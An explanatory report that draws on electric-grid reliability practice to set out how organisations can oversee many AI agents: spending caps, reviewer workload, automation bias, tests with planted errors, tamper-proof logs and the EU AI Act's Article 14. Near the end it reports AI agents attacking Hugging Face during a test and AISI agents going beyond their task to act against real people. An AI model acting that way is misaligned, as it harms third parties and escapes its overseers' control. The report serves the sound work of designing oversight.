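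No single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought operators together to plan a joint stop, and it is unclear whether an operator that triggered one would be legally protected. An organisation can still limit its own agents' actions and spending, including how much they risk with any one unknown counterparty. For example, if its agents may commit at most $500 to each unknown counterparty and $10,000 a day to all such counterparties combined, those caps limit its direct spending losses even when it can't stop anyone else's agents.

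## Preparing the people on watch and checking that they can cope

Automatic limits act in seconds, but only in the conditions their designers planned for. Generators already running at full power can't make up for one that fails, and a limit on refunds does nothing if somebody switched it off during last week's busy period. Once the fast actions are automatic, people's main job is to keep the system in a state that the devices can handle. They also have to deal with slow problems while there is still time, and change the rules after something goes wrong.

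### Staying ready for the next failure

On the grid, the N-1 rule defines that state. Suppose three identical lines carry 900 MW into a city, and each can carry 500 MW in an emergency. If one line trips, the other two carry 450 MW each, so the grid complies with the rule. But the rule then applies to the two remaining lines. If one of those tripped, the last line would carry all 900 MW. The operators must therefore cut the total flow to 500 MW, perhaps by starting power stations inside the city, even though neither line is overloaded yet.

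When exceeding a limit could start a cascade, NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires a company to get back under it within a time fixed in advance, which is never more than 30 minutes according to ps-wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*. The company must also ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. In August 2003, the software that made these assessments for FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was not fully working for about four hours. Where limits for the same equipment differ, companies must now use the strictest, which would have been 1,076 MVA for the Sammis-Star line.

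European operators have a similar duty but no fixed deadline. They must regain compliance "as soon as reasonably practicable", as quoted in the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid can be in an "alert state" even when every line and voltage is within limits, if a single failure on the operator's list would breach those limits.

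An organisation with many AI agents can likewise ask whether its system would still work safely if it lost any one model, tool, data source or reviewer. The answer depends on what counts as one element. If 200 agents run on the same model, a fault in that model is a single failure that affects all 200.

### Authority to cut load, and practice in using it

NERC's standard requires each transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Generator operators and distributors must obey unless an instruction is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements, so they can't refuse because they would lose revenue.

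The standard doesn't explicitly mention cutting load. Another NERC standard, EOP-011, requires plans for operators to cut load by hand quickly enough for the emergency. FirstEnergy probably could not have cut load that quickly in 2003.

Operators may still hesitate to black out thousands of people to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force therefore recommended shielding operators from lawsuits if they cut load under approved guidelines. It also wanted regulators to state publicly that such a cut is not a sign of operator failure.

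People who run the North American transmission grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep through further training. After the 2003 blackout, NERC called for at least five days a year of emergency training and drills, using realistic simulations. Reliability coordinators must also hold two restoration drills a year. But training can't prepare operators for a setting that nobody has told them about. Certification was already compulsory in 2011, when no operator was watching the 8,000-ampere setting that cut off San Diego.

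Reid and colleagues recommend giving people who supervise AI agents the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, reverse actions that haven't taken full effect, or switch to manual work. Otherwise reviewers "can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene". Managers can undermine this authority without withdrawing it, for example by tying reviewers' bonuses to the number of cases closed, which gives reviewers a good reason not to stop 200 agents on a suspicion.

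A drill would show whether reviewers can, in practice, use their authority to stop the agents. At a quiet time, the organisation could introduce a harmless fault without warning the reviewers and time how long they take to notice it, decide what to do and stop every agent. If they take longer than the response window, the agents' action needs an automatic limit.

### How many alarms a person can handle

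Operators can't act early if they miss the warning among hundreds of others. The best-known recommended alarm rates come from process plants such as refineries. They appear in EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, and in the American standard ISA-18.2:

| Alarms for one operator | Assessment |
|---|---|
| About 6 an hour on average | Very likely to be acceptable |
| About 12 an hour on average | The most an operator can manage |
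| More than 10 in ten minutes | An alarm flood |

Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that poor alarm design had contributed to the accident.

These rates are guidance for process plants and are not binding on grid control rooms. They are based more on experience than on precise measurement, but they give designers a reason to remove alarms that require no action and to combine those with a common cause. Too few alarms can also mislead operators. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm software failed, and its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had happened. NERC now requires a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software has stopped.

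### Why reviewers approve mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automatic system's output over other evidence. In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an automatic aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, about two-thirds of those with the aid followed it.

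Experience helps people catch an automated system's mistakes, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

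Reviewers also do worse when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer of good AI agents also sees few errors, so making the agents more reliable can make the reviewer less likely to catch the errors that remain.

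The evidence on approval fatigue is less direct. In 2017 Ancker and colleagues studied 112 doctors and other clinicians who received automatic reminders about patients' care. With each extra reminder during a visit, the likelihood that they accepted one fell by about 30 per cent. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders probably involved sicker patients and less time, so it doesn't prove that repetition caused the fall.

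None of these people were approving the actions of AI agents, and the size of the effect may be quite different for people who do. But the direction is consistent enough that an organisation should test its own reviewers before relying on them. Reviewers may do better if they have no other tasks. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people often missed the failures of an automatic system when they had two other tasks, but monitored it well when that was their only task.

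Reviewers may also get less help from automatic monitors in future. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### How many reviewers 200 agents need

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If 200 agents each refer one case to a person every ten hours, there will be 20 cases an hour to review. At three minutes per case, that would take up all of one reviewer's time.

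One reviewer is not enough, even though the average workload just fits. Cases arrive irregularly, and time lost while the queue is empty can't be used later when several arrive together. If both arrivals and review times vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = review time × load / (1 − load)

where load is the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up.

| Cases an hour for one reviewer | Load | Average wait |
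|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Two reviewers who share one queue of 20 cases an hour are each busy half the time, and the average wait is about a minute. Each handles ten cases an hour, which is between the acceptable and maximum alarm rates. But if one of them is ill, the other is fully occupied and the queue grows again, so a team that followed the N-1 rule would need three reviewers.

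Suppose a shared fault makes every agent refer a case at once. The 200 cases are ten hours of work, so two reviewers need five hours, or ten if other cases keep arriving at the usual rate. If each case needs an answer within 30 minutes, they will reach only 20 of the 200. Clearing them all within 30 minutes would take 20 reviewers, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Someone has to decide beforehand whether an unanswered request, as in the other 180 cases, counts as approved or refused. Treating it as approved lets the fault through, while treating it as refused stops the agents' work, which does no harm except in jobs where delay is dangerous.

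The software can also group cases that share a cause. A reviewer who checks ten of the 200 and finds the same fault in each can pause all the agents within half an hour. Approving all 200 after checking only ten would be much riskier, because some of the other 190 might be different.

Slowing the agents when the queue grows, as Reid and colleagues recommend, works well for a gradual increase. If referrals doubled to 40 an hour, they would fully occupy two reviewers. Slowing the 100 least urgent agents to a quarter of their normal speed would cut referrals to 25 an hour and the reviewers' load to 63 per cent. It would not help with the 200 simultaneous cases, because they are already in the queue.

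### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Reviewers can keep a queue short without reading the cases. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the agents, and planting known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. Airports run a similar test by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage.

In the example, reviewers see 160 cases in an eight-hour day. Eight planted errors a day would take 24 minutes to review and provide 40 tests in a five-day week. If the reviewers caught 34 of the 40, the detection rate would be 85 per cent, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 70 to 94 per cent. If they also rejected 17 genuine errors that week, there were probably about 20 in total, of which about three got through.

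That estimate depends on the quality of the planted errors. Obvious errors make reviewers look better than they are, and reviewers will learn to recognise errors that the testers reuse. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying near misses from past work. People with plenty of time first work out the right answer, and the organisation then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal load.

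Wolfe's experiment suggests that planted errors may also improve detection by making errors more common. For the same reason, a one-day audit with many planted errors would overstate how well reviewers do on other days. The system must also block any planted action that a reviewer approves, or the test itself will cause harm.

Reviewers can pass such a test without understanding the system as a whole, so Reid and colleagues also propose giving them a finished piece of work and asking what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The researchers would also reserve some decisions for people to make without the agents, which helps with the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

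### Records that investigators can use

After a failure, people need reliable records to work out which rule to change. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had to work out the order of thousands of events from recorders whose clocks were often inaccurate. A NERC standard, PRC-002, now requires recorders at important substations to keep time to within two milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time.

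AI agents' steps usually take seconds, so their logs rarely need that precision, but the clocks still have to agree. If two computers' clocks differ by two seconds, a log can show a refund before the permission that allowed it. Numbering each request and carrying the number through every later step helps establish the order even when the clocks are wrong.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and users of agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. Reid and colleagues add that every running copy of an agent needs its own lasting identity, linked to a named person. If 200 copies share one account, the payment system's log will record that the account issued a refund but not which agent did. The logs also need to be stored where the agents can't edit them.

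Grid companies have to investigate small events as well as blackouts. Under another standard, PRC-004, an owner generally has 120 days after a breaker operates to determine whether its protection system misoperated. NERC also publishes short "lessons learned" from events that few people outside the industry would notice, so that other companies can check for the same weaknesses before they cause failures. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026) lists two new ones, one about a control system's switch to its backup and one about a loss of telecommunications after poor oversight of a contractor.

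### Why AI has no comparable investigation system

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate for six days. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their requests for data. The newsletter Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to give this access or publish so much detail.

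The resulting 91-page report shows that outside investigation is possible. But the investigators depended on the company for evidence about the tens of thousands of agents the test had launched. Another company could refuse an investigation, or agree to one only when it expected to look good. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

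The law had to force power companies into their system too, but they have a stronger reason to cooperate than AI companies do. A neighbour's mistake can black out their customers within seconds, and a blackout is impossible to hide. An AI company may be the only one to know that its agents misbehaved. Reid and colleagues point out that public incident databases mostly contain dramatic failures, while subtler ones that companies find internally go unreported.

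Some organisations do publish their own failures. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. Most testing resumed about two months later.

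*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the European Union's AI Office some of the powers a grid investigator would want. For certain AI systems, the office can inspect premises, question staff and order companies to keep data. But it may use what it collects only to enforce the law. Publishing lessons from near misses that broke no rule would need a different arrangement.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

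Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
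- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union postponed it in July. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary retailer's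 refund agents would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires more than a stop button. Its requirement that systems halt in a safe state is useful, since agents that stop halfway through a payment can cause problems. Its weakest part is the requirement to stay aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, so telling reviewers about it is unlikely to be enough. Article 14 also doesn't limit a reviewer's load or require providers to test reviewers with planted errors, though a provider could use both measures as evidence of effective oversight.

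A stop button shortens only the last step of a response. In the earlier refund example, the agents issued $600,000 of refunds in the 25 minutes that people took to stop them. If reaching every agent took five of those minutes, a button that stopped them all instantly would reduce the total only to $480,000, far more than an automatic limit would allow. The button is still worth having for faults that no limit detects, provided someone has practised using it and knows they are allowed to.
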